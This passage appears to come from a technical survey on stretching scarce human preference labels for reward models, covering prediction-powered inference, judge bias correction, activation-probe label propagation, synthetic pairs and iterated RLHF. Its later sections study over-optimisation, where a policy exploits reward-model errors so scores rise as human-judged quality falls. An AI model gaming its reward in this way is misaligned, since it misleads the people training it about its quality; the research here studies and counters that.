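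The benefit also depends on whether the unlabelled answers come from the same language models as the labelled ones. In a test with simulated users and 20% of their labels flipped, machine-labelled answers added 3.2 points when they came from the same models and 0.7 points when they all came from other models.

One weakness is that the curve uses the same pairs that trained the reward model. Training has already pushed apart the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, so the curve is probably overconfident about new answers. Separate calibration labels would avoid this, but some users have only 12 labelled pairs. Another weakness is that each round restarts only a small scoring layer. The 8-billion-parameter reward model beneath it stays frozen, so any bias in how that model represents answers remains after every restart.

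### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a developer only needs to estimate a quantity, such as how often people prefer a new policy's answers, without training a model. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for making such estimates from a few human labels and many machine labels.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic data to illustrate the problem. People would accept 73.3% of a system's answers, but an automatic judge accepts 70%. With 100 human labels, the 95% interval for the human acceptance rate runs from 65% to 82%. With 5,000 machine labels, the interval is much narrower but excludes the true rate.

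PPI uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and then removes it. Suppose that people accept 74 of the 100 answers they check, and the judge accepts 71 of the same 100. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the machine labels on the 5,000 answers that people have not checked, which gives 0.70.
2. On the 100 answers with both labels, subtract each machine label from the human one and average the differences, which gives 0.74 − 0.71 = 0.03.
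3. Add the two results, which gives 0.73.

The method helps because its second step is precise. If people and the judge disagree on only nine answers, most of the differences between their labels are zero, so the average difference varies less from sample to sample than the average human label does.

A tuning factor λ controls how much the machine labels count:

estimate = λ × (machine average on unchecked answers) + average of (human − λ × machine) on checked answers

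At λ = 0 the machine labels drop out, and λ = 1 gives the calculation above. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(human, machine) / [(1 + n/N) Var(machine)]

where n is the number of checked answers and N the number of unchecked ones. Suppose that six of the nine disagreements are answers that only people accept, and three are answers that only the judge accepts. The best λ is then 0.74.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
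|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 0.740 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 100 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 0.730 | 0.67 to 0.79 | About 206 |
| PPI with λ = 0.74 | 0.733 | 0.68 to 0.79 | About 245 |
| Machine labels only | 0.700 | 0.69 to 0.71 | None, because the estimate is biased |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when machine labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between human and machine scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.78, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) saves about 60%. A judge whose scores correlate negatively with human scores is also useful, because squaring removes the sign.

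For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even with a badly biased judge, as long as the checked answers are a random sample. Corrections collected by searching for mistakes are not a random sample. If people checked only suspicious answers, the average difference would exaggerate the judge's error on the unchecked ones, so the developer should use random audits or weight each label according to its known chance of selection.

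*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested PPI and a related method, DSL, by fitting logistic regressions to four collections of short texts. On average, both methods came closer to a reference model than a small set of expert labels alone did. DSL did better than PPI overall but was less consistent across datasets.

### Why the saving is often less than half

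The worked example has a favourable judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the gain is often much smaller. They consider a model that succeeds on a share b of its prompts and a judge that agrees with the true verdict at a rate a. If a is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth can't exceed one half. No unbiased method can then do better than doubling the number of true labels, however many machine labels it uses. (The proof assumes random sampling and a method that ignores the content of the prompts.)

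Counting the judge's mistakes helps explain the limit. Suppose people accept 95 of 100 answers instead of 74, and the judge still disagrees with them on nine. People alone accept six of those, and the judge alone accepts three. The judge's nine mistakes now outnumber the five failures it is supposed to find. Its agreement rate is still 91%, but the squared correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.07, and with PPI, 100 human labels are worth only about 108 used alone. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many human labels a judge will save.

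The condition fails if the judge is more reliable than the model it evaluates, as in the original example, where agreement was 91% and the model succeeded 74% of the time. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. When judging is much easier than answering, a judge may be accurate enough to save more than half the labels even on the best models.

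Comparisons between two policies of similar strength usually fall outside the condition, because b is near 0.5 and most judges agree with people more often than that. Even so, the judge saves only a modest number of human labels. If both policies win half the time and the judge's errors are balanced, the correlation between its labels and human labels is 2a − 1. A judge that agrees with people 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other, makes 100 human labels worth about 127. Making them worth 200 takes an agreement rate of about 85%.

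The experiments by Dorner and colleagues fit these figures. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the best possible gain approached a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On the MMLU exam, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain a little, bringing it slightly above two for Llama 3 70B.

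The theorem also clarifies the scope of the limit that *ABC-Align* cited for self-training. It concerns how precisely anyone can estimate an average, not how many human labels a reward model needs to learn a preference.

A single λ can waste good machine labels if the judge is reliable on some topics and misleading on others. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct an extreme case in which predictions rise with the true value in one half of the data and fall with it in the other half. The two effects cancel, so the overall correlation and the best λ are both zero. Using only the predictions from the first half reduces the estimate's variance by up to 16% in this example. The estimate stays unbiased because they apply the same filter to labelled and unlabelled data.

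A model that judges chatbot answers could have the same problem if its labels matched human labels on code but favored the condolence letters that people disliked. A developer could calculate λ separately for each topic, but each topic would then need enough human labels to estimate a correlation.

### Putting the correction into the training loss

Xu and Sun also write PPI as a loss, which suggests a way to train models with it:

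average loss on human labels + λ × (average machine-label loss on unlabelled pairs − average machine-label loss on labelled pairs)

In the one-parameter reward model, with all 100 human labels for B and every self-label at 0.80, the fitted probability of A is

p = 0 + λ(0.80 − 0.80) = 0

The dilution seen with the pooled loss, which gave 0.792, is gone. The self-labels cancel out because they are the same on labelled and unlabelled pairs. They would matter only if the labelled pairs were unrepresentative, for example if the model's average probability for A were 0.80 overall but 0.70 on the labelled pairs. A probability of zero is only as reliable as the sample used to estimate it, and a hundred pairs chosen because the model was wrong on them are a poor sample of all pairs.

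The subtracted term also causes a problem in large networks, because it lowers the loss when the model disagrees with the machine label on pairs that people have labelled. Suppose the machine gave A a probability of 0.80 and a person picked B. With λ = 1, the slope of the loss on that pair is 0.80 at every margin, so the loss falls without limit as the margin decreases. In a model with a few shared parameters, the unlabelled pairs prevent this. A network that can memorise individual pairs could keep lowering the loss without learning anything general, worsening the overfitting that large weights cause. Training only a small layer on a frozen model, or stopping early, should reduce this risk.

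*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction when fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The method ranks chatbots using human votes, an AI judge's predictions and a large set of unlabelled prompts. It weights each human vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform chose that pair of chatbots, so it works even when earlier votes influence which chatbots people compare next. A separate λ for each pair of chatbots reduces the judge's influence where its predictions are poor.

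In experiments with real prompts, answers and AI scores, the method gave more precise rankings than human labels alone. In fully synthetic experiments, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. Sargent and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect judge, the platform must keep choosing some pairs at random. These results are encouraging for reward models because the loss is the same. But the model here has only one score per chatbot and never has to score an answer it hasn't seen, so it avoids the memorising that makes the corrected loss risky for a network.

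### When can a judge's bias be measured at all?

PPI removes a judge's average error without identifying its cause. A developer might prefer to identify a specific bias, such as a preference for long answers, and subtract it from every machine label. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the developer can't determine the size of such a bias from the judge's comparisons alone.

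They write the log odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B as

θ(A) − θ(B) + c(x(A) − x(B)) + κ

where θ is an answer's quality, x records whether it is elaborate (1) or terse (0), c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers, and κ is its bias towards the answer it sees first. Suppose the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one with log odds of 1, and κ is zero. The elaborate answer may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased. The two may be equally good and the bias 1, or the elaborate answer may be worse by 1 and the bias 2. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so further comparisons can't help.

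In 48 sets of real judgements, every value of c fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. A developer can measure the position bias κ by showing the same two answers in both orders.

Statistical corrections for length still produce a number, but it depends on an assumption, typically that quality is unrelated to length. They therefore attribute to bias any part of apparent quality that varies with length. If good answers really are longer, the correction removes some of their quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that the correction stopped helping once the correlation between true quality and elaborateness reached a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up. It improved results on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers and worsened them on two others.

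Researchers used a few trusted human labels to test whether correcting an AI judge for a bias improved its agreement with people, and applied the correction only if it did. With at least ten trusted labels, the test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although the sample can only bound the true error rate at 6%. The test needs few labels because it answers a single yes-or-no question about the judge, but it has to be repeated for each judge, bias and task. Among 15 AI judges, correcting for elaborateness helped five cheap ones find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers in a set of 30, but did nothing for the most capable models.

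The alternative is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and have the judge compare each with other answers. The two versions are equally good, so any consistent difference in how the judge rates them measures the bias. The comparisons need no human labels, but someone still has to decide whether the extra words add anything a reader would value.

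## Can one correction be extended to many similar cases?

A developer can use each human label to label similar pairs, turning a few hundred judgements into thousands of labels. The added labels provide information about which other pairs a correction applies to. Giving the correction more weight doesn't provide this information.

In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) extended human choices to similar paths in a simulated maze. People watched two paths and picked the better one. The researchers grouped paths that stayed close together at every step, then ranked the groups by people's choices between their members. A path from a higher group counted as better than a path from a lower one. This turned 100 human choices into 4,115 and raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 79.8% to 84.7%. With 200 human choices, accuracy hardly changed (89.6% before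 and 89.3% after). When the researchers alternated between collecting choices and retraining the policy, extending the choices made the policy worse.

Distance is a sensible measure of similarity in a maze, where position is nearly all that matters. But two text answers can be similar in topic, length, tone or the mistake they contain, and a human label doesn't record which of these the person cared about.

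### A correction that teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

r = a × correct + b × long

where each feature is 1 or 0. It starts at a = 0.5 and b = 1, so it values length more than correctness. The policy writes a long wrong answer and a short correct one, and the model gives the correct answer a margin of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A person picks the correct answer.

The correction is right, but the two answers differ in both features, so each training step raises a and lowers b by the same amount. If training continues until the margin reaches 3, a rises by 1.75 to 2.25 and b falls by 1.75 to −0.75. The model now rewards correctness more, but it also penalizes length. The table shows the margin in favour of the answer that people prefer.

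| Preferred answer and its rival | Before | After the correction | With a contrasting pair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct, long wrong | −0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Long correct, short wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Correct and wrong, same length | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Long thorough, short thin, both correct | 1 | −0.75 | 0 |

The model used to rank the pair in the bottom row correctly and now gets it wrong. A developer could easily miss this, because accuracy on the other kinds of pair has stayed the same or improved.

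Extending the correction to a thousand more pairs of short correct and long wrong answers would not help, because training on them keeps raising a and lowering b as the margins grow. It would help to add a contrasting pair, in which a person prefers a long correct answer to a short wrong one. Training both pairs to a margin of 3 requires a = 3 and b = 0. Length then has no effect on the reward, so the developer still needs a label on a pair like the one in the bottom row to teach the model that people value thoroughness.

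### Labelling with a probe on the model's internal states

While a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found that the average activations for preferred and rejected answers differ, even in models with no preference training. They use this difference to extend a small set of labels:

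1. Run the language model on both answers in each of 500 labelled pairs, and record the activations at the last token in layers near the middle of the network.
2. Fit a probe, p = σ(w·h + c), which predicts from the activations h whether people preferred an answer. The vector w and the number c are all that it learns.
3. Run the model on up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and mark the answer with the higher p as the winner.
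4. Train a policy on these labels.

The third step depends only on the sign of w·(h_A − h_B), so the 500 judgements affect the new labels only through w, a single direction in activation space. If the rejected answers in the labelled pairs are both wrong and long, that direction will probably reflect both correctness and length.

The probe agreed with the original labels on 58–62% of held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 60–63% from UltraFeedback, and 75–80% from Nectar, another public dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif argue that the result on Anthropic's data is near the highest possible score, because annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of those pairs. But as with InstructGPT's labellers, the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine the highest possible score, and a perfect model could score anywhere from 63% to about 75%.

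Compared with the probe, an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on the same 500 labels did slightly worse on Anthropic's data, five points worse on UltraFeedback, and ten points better on Nectar. The probe's clearest advantage is that it takes less than a minute to fit.

The researchers compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained directly on various numbers of original labels, using an AI judge to pick the better answers. On Anthropic's data, the policies trained on the probe's labels beat those trained on 1,000 original labels for four of the five language models, and lost to those trained on 2,500 for all five. So with this method, 500 human labels did roughly as well as 1,000 to 2,500 would have without it, a useful gain but much less than the hundredfold saving in the paper's conclusion.

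### Why the training loss changes the result

Those comparisons used DPO, and the larger claim depends on another loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Both losses work with the gap

g = log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π₀(loser))

which is positive if training has made the winner more likely relative to the loser. DPO minimises −log σ(βg), which keeps falling as the gap grows. IPO minimises (g − 1/(2β))², so it aims for a fixed gap and penalises anything larger. Galatolo and Beloucif set β to 0.1, which makes the target gap 5.

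Suppose 60% of the labels are right and the policy has to give every pair the same gap. The best gap is then 4.1 under DPO and 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 under IPO, so IPO moves the policy about a quarter as far. If the policy can instead memorise individual pairs, DPO keeps widening the gap on every wrong label, whereas IPO stops at 5.

An experiment with soft labels supports this explanation. When the smallest model was trained with DPO on hard probe labels, it lost 63% of comparisons with a policy trained on 50,000 original labels. Giving the preferred response in each pair a probability of 0.6 instead of 1 reduced the losses to 33%. The drop came mostly from more ties, as wins rose only from 17% to 25%.

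Four people who did not write the paper also compared answers from some of the policies. They judged 250 pairs in total, about 40 for each comparison in the table.

| Policy trained on probe labels | Against 50,000 original labels: win / tie / loss | Against random labels: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 22% / 17% / 61% | 42% / 30% / 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 21% / 14% / 65% | 28% / 44% / 28% |
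| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 76% / 5% / 19% | 53% / 21% / 26% |

With IPO, 500 human labels seem to beat 50,000. The sample is small, with a 95% interval for the win rate of roughly 63% to 89%, but the bigger problem is that the opponent may have been weak. According to the AI judge, the same Llama policy trained on probe labels lost to the model it started from, with 29% wins and 49% losses. It also lost to a policy trained with IPO on random labels, with 28% wins and 54% losses. (The human annotators preferred the probe's policy in that comparison, so the paper's claim that the human and automated results agree throughout is wrong.)

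On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels in all ten settings. Random labels have an average target gap of zero, so they probably leave the policy close to where it started. If a nearly unchanged policy beat one trained on the probe's labels, then IPO training was making the policy worse, and beating another IPO policy is poor evidence that the probe's labels were good.

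Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds, and grouped its conversations by the participants' age and location. Preferred and rejected answers had distinct average activations in pretrained models, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the versions that developers had already trained on other people's preferences. A developer who wants to correct a model's mainstream bias may therefore get better results by fitting the probe on the pretrained version.

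One test of this used 500 labels from people in Africa aged 18 to 24. In six of eight settings, the resulting policy's answers were closer to those the group had preferred than were the answers of a policy trained on all of the group's labels. The comparison used a text-similarity score, and nobody from the group judged the answers.

Nothing in the probe's output shows when it has learned the wrong feature. Keeping only its most confident labels barely improved accuracy. On Nectar, its mistakes were associated with differences in length, and the researchers suggest fitting it on pairs of similar length. That would work for the reward model in the example above only if the developer already suspected that length was the problem.

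### Making new pairs in the model's representation space

A developer can also create new training pairs from the labelled ones. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method that does this without writing new text. LENS compresses the vector that a language model computes for each answer into a code of 16 numbers. It does so with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short, noisy code. An extra loss term pushes the codes of preferred and rejected answers apart. LENS then adds random noise to the codes and decodes them into new vectors. A small reward model trains on pairs that combine the original and synthetic vectors.

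The experiments started with 1,000 labelled pairs. The reward model then chose the best of 16 answers to each new prompt, and a stronger reward model from the Skywork series scored the chosen answer. The table compares LENS with the usual approach, in which a language model writes new answers, an existing reward model labels them, and the developer fine-tunes a full reward model on the labelled answers.

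| Size of training set | Anthropic's data: new text | Anthropic's data: LENS | Summaries: new text | Summaries: LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 pairs | 1.49 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 2 times | 1.57 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| 4 times | 1.78 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| 8 times | 1.93 | 2.20 | 1.23 | 1.48 |

Once synthetic pairs were added, LENS did better on both datasets at every size. Generating the largest set took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for new text. Adding noise directly to the answer vectors, without the autoencoder, gave almost no improvement. With 100 labelled pairs, fourfold synthesis raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. Collecting 1,000 real pairs instead gave 1.43, so synthesis gave about a third of the gain from 900 more human labels.

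Tao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the margin of a synthetic pair, as judged by the best reward model of the type they use:

synthetic margin ≥ original margin − C₁s√d − C₂ε

where s is the size of the noise, d the length of the code, ε the error in reconstructing a vector, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the original margin is large, the synthetic pair keeps its order. If the person was deciding between two nearly equal answers, noise can reverse the order while the label stays the same. Too little noise also hurts, because the new pairs are nearly copies. In their tests, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 for a variance of 1.

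The bound covers which of the two answers ranks higher, not why. A synthetic pair made from a short correct answer and a long wrong one will usually keep both differences, so a reward model trained on eight times as many pairs would learn the same mixture of correctness and brevity. The extra loss term could make this worse by separating the codes along whatever distinguishes winners from losers. People can't check the new pairs, because the synthetic vectors have no text to read. The gains in the table also come from a reward model's scores. GPT-4 preferred a policy fine-tuned on LENS's choices to one fine-tuned on the text method's choices 61% of the time, but the paper's main comparisons include no human judges.

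### Showing an AI judge what people decided in similar cases

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest project to extend human labels. It gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million for training. The project began with 80,000 seed pairs and built up to about one million over eight rounds of combined human and AI labelling. The paper reports that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The actual number was probably far lower, because it also reports that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. Even 500,000 pairs would equal less than 2% of the final training set.

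Before anyone judges a pair, a language model writes a description of it. The description gives the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, what qualities the user wants, and a guideline for judging that pair. The system converts the conversation and description into a vector and treats pairs with nearby vectors as similar.

The researchers use this similarity to choose which unlabelled pairs to label and which human-labelled examples to show the AI judges. For each human-labelled pair, they check the probability p that the reward model gives to the human choice. If p is 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight similar unlabelled pairs. If p is higher, they retrieve 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is one pair when p is 0.9. Several AI judges then label the retrieved pairs, and the prompt for each judgement includes up to eight similar pairs with their human labels. During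 these rounds, the reward model trains on the AI labels, while the human labels serve as examples and as a test. The AI labels therefore can't outweigh the human ones in the loss, but a human correction can affect the reward model only through the judges' labels.

The retrieved examples seem to extend corrections to similar cases. They raised the judges' agreement with trusted human labels from 87% to 93% on objective pairs and from 77% to 84% on subjective ones. The examples and the test pairs came from the same human-labelled set, so close resemblances between them may have contributed to these gains.

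Other experiments tried to isolate the human contribution. In one round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Retrieved examples were worth 0.9 points. A separate test compared three ways for people to work:

| Information available to annotators | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
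|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The above, plus the AI-written description | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The above, plus search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Most of the gain came from annotators who could look up facts, run code and question a language model before deciding. Annotators without this help contributed little more than the AI judges did. This is a good reason to give annotators such tools, but it makes the result weak evidence about human taste, especially since about three-quarters of the pairs were objective and the annotators prioritized those.

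The difference was larger over eight rounds. Human-guided filtering raised the score to 79.0, and to 83.0 when the researchers also reversed rejected labels and added them back. Without human examples or annotators, the corresponding scores were 74.2 and 74.5. That comparison probably understates the human contribution, because the version without people still used reward models from the human-guided process.

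For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the researchers relied on the reward model, the AI judges and a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed. When two older Skywork reward models were the filter, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones.

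Retrieval partly protects against the mistake in the worked example. The similarity score depends on the conversation and the description, so a correction about a wrong medical answer should spread to other medical questions, not to every long answer. The AI judge can also read both answers and identify the wrong one. However, if all eight examples favour the shorter answer, the judge may copy that pattern. The human check would show some loss of accuracy, but the developer could trace it to length only by reporting agreement separately for pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where it lost.

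### Turning corrections into written rules

The guidelines in *Skywork-Reward-V2* are a simple form of written rule. A developer could go further and ask a language model to read a few dozen corrections, infer the criteria behind them, and apply those criteria to the rest of the data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues instead started with 16 principles they wrote by hand.

Skywork's evidence is encouraging but indirect, because its language models wrote a guideline for each pair instead of inferring general rules from human choices. People who checked 500 descriptions gave the guidelines an average of 4.0 out of 5 and the lists of desired qualities 4.5. In early experiments, the researchers also found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, and that stating the preference for each pair could prevent this. They left the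 details out of their main results because they had not studied the effect enough.

A rule inferred from corrections can still pick the wrong feature. If ten people reject ten long wrong answers, "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the shorter answer" explain their choices equally well. But a person can read the second rule, see that it is wrong, and delete it before the AI judge uses it to label anything. Nobody can inspect the direction w in a probe in the same way. Someone still has to check the labels, because the judge may misapply a sensible rule, for example by interpreting "thorough" as "long".

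### Testing one feature at a time

The most direct way to find the wrong feature is to change only that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this by building counterfactual pairs of answers for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model first rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other, so any general effect of rewriting should be present in both.

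The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements on every pair. They then measured skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and compared it with the same share for people. They also measured miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority.

Models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, with a miscalibration of about 15%, but disagreed with them on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Human judgements are therefore needed to identify which preferences need correcting, because a strong preference is not in itself a fault.

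Some of these preferences may come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the counterfactual pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

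To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data and labeled the exaggerated version as rejected in every pair. The table shows the averages across features.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between model and human skew | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Miscalibration | 39.4% | 32.5% |

Overall performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The difference in skew halved, but miscalibration fell by only about a sixth. The models seem to have learned more about how often people prefer a feature than about when they prefer it. For example, a model can prefer longer answers as often as people do, but in the wrong cases.

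Always labelling the exaggerated version as the loser risks the same overcorrection as in the worked example. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time in these tests, so a model that always rejected it would disagree with them on about half the pairs.

A developer can check a batch of corrections by using counterfactual pairs to measure skew and miscalibration before and after training on it. In the worked example, the model would prefer the longer of two correct answers before the correction and the shorter one afterwards, even though the corrected pair looks fixed. With three judgements on each of 100 pairs, the test needs 300 human judgements per feature, which the developer can reuse for later versions of the reward model.

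The test covers only the features that someone thought to vary, and it can miss mistakes even in those. For example, if the longer versions add only padding, people will probably prefer the shorter ones, and a reward model that has learned to dislike all long answers will pass. The test can catch that mistake only if some of the longer versions add information that a reader would want.

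## Do corrections still hold after the policy changes?

A correction that passes these tests can still lose its effect as the policy changes. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy gradually produces answers unlike the ones people judged. If the reward model scores some of these new answers too high, training leads the policy to produce more of them.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and learns from the one with the highest score. True quality and the reward model's error each have a standard deviation of 1 across answers. On average, the winning score is 2.5 points above the mean, and half of that lead is error. If corrections halve the error's standard deviation, the lead falls to 2.0 points, of which only 0.4 is error. But the corrections reduce the error only on answers like those people judged. Once the policy writes other kinds of answers, the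 error may return to its old size, even though the reward model still ranks every corrected pair correctly.

In this calculation, picking the highest-scoring answer always improves true quality a little, but real policies often do worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how a policy trained on a fixed reward model usually improves by human standards for a while, then often gets worse even as its scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A likely reason is that reward models make larger errors on unusual answers.

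Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this effect in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies using the first model's scores. The two models scored the policy's answers similarly for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second. The true error could be larger than this gap, because the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

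More labels of the same kind can also stop adding useful information, as with the stock refusals of Anthropic's early assistants. In the harmlessness data for those assistants, workers had picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn, so more of these labels would have taught the policy what to avoid but little about how to write a better reply.

### Iterated training

Bai and colleagues responded with a loop that they called iterated online RLHF:

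1. Train the best policy you can on the current reward model's scores.
2. Ask people to compare that policy's answers.
3. Mix the new comparisons with the old ones and train a new reward model on all of them.
4. Train a new policy on the new scores, then return to step 2.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic collected new human comparisons and updated the reward model and policy about once a week. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, Anthropic collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* updates the reward model and policy much more often, after every 64 choices.

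The final reward model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest models, 70% from models that used rejection sampling, and 67% from the newest policies. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so lower accuracy on new answers doesn't show that old corrections no longer hold.

To check that the loop helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of early answers. They trained another with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the early, rejection-sampling and newest answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and this gain must have come from which answers people had judged. But the newer answers were both better and closer to what the policy now writes, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also covered only helpfulness and used no machine labels.

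### What to keep between rounds

A developer who runs this loop must decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares the options over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers and judged answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 or 160 million.

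Keeping all past labels worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave smaller gains. All three did much better than a single round, after which the 7-billion-parameter judge gave strongly optimised policies negative scores. But by round four, keeping all the labels meant training on four times as many. With equal numbers of labels, a mixture of old and new did only slightly better than the newest alone. The old labels therefore seem to have helped mainly by making the training set larger, which is also how Wolf and colleagues explain the result.

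With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results from keeping all the labels.

Neither averaging the reward models' scores nor taking the lowest score reliably preserves a new correction. Suppose three old reward models score a wrong answer 1 point above the right one, and the newest, trained on corrections, scores it 2 points below. The wrong answer still scores higher on average, by (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25 points. Taking the lowest score keeps a correction that lowers an answer's score, but not one that raises it, because an older model's lower score still counts.

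Wolf and colleagues, like Bai and colleagues, started every reward model from the same base model, so neither experiment compares a fresh reward model with one that continues training. Starting fresh should still help corrections, because there are no parameter changes from earlier rounds to undo.

Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round gave the most reliable results. When training continued from the last policy instead, the policy couldn't recover from over-optimisation in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters helped on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. Correcting a reward model may therefore not repair a policy that has already exploited the reward model's mistakes.

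Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues use an idea from performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later receive, to explain why the loop may never settle. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. One condition for reliably reaching this point is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition. The experiment was small, and its labels came from one consistent judge.

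### Updating on new answers without new labels

Because every round of this loop needs more human labels, some researchers have tried to update the reward model using only the policy's new answers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described an early method, MetaRM, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They found that as the policy changes, the reward model gives the policy's answers increasingly similar scores. MetaRM is designed to spread these scores out while the reward model still learns from the original human pairs.

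For k new answers to a prompt, with scores r₁ to r_k, it measures the spread as

J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|) over all pairs of answers

Each update starts with a temporary step that increases J. The method then computes the usual loss L on human pairs at the temporary parameters and applies that gradient to the original ones. For a small temporary step of size η, this approximately minimises

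L + η ∇L·∇J

The second term is lowest when a change that spreads out the new scores also reduces the loss on the human pairs. Reversing the order of all the scores leaves J unchanged, so the information about which answer is better comes only from the old human labels.

The table shows how often human judges preferred the resulting policy to the model it started from.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
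|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

The win rate of policies trained with MetaRM peaked in the third or fourth round and then fell. In the fourth round on dialogue, the reward kept rising while human judges liked the answers less, which is consistent with over-optimisation. The best policies also beat one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but they had several rounds of training, so it is hard to say how much MetaRM itself contributed.

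### What anchors SAVE to human judgement?

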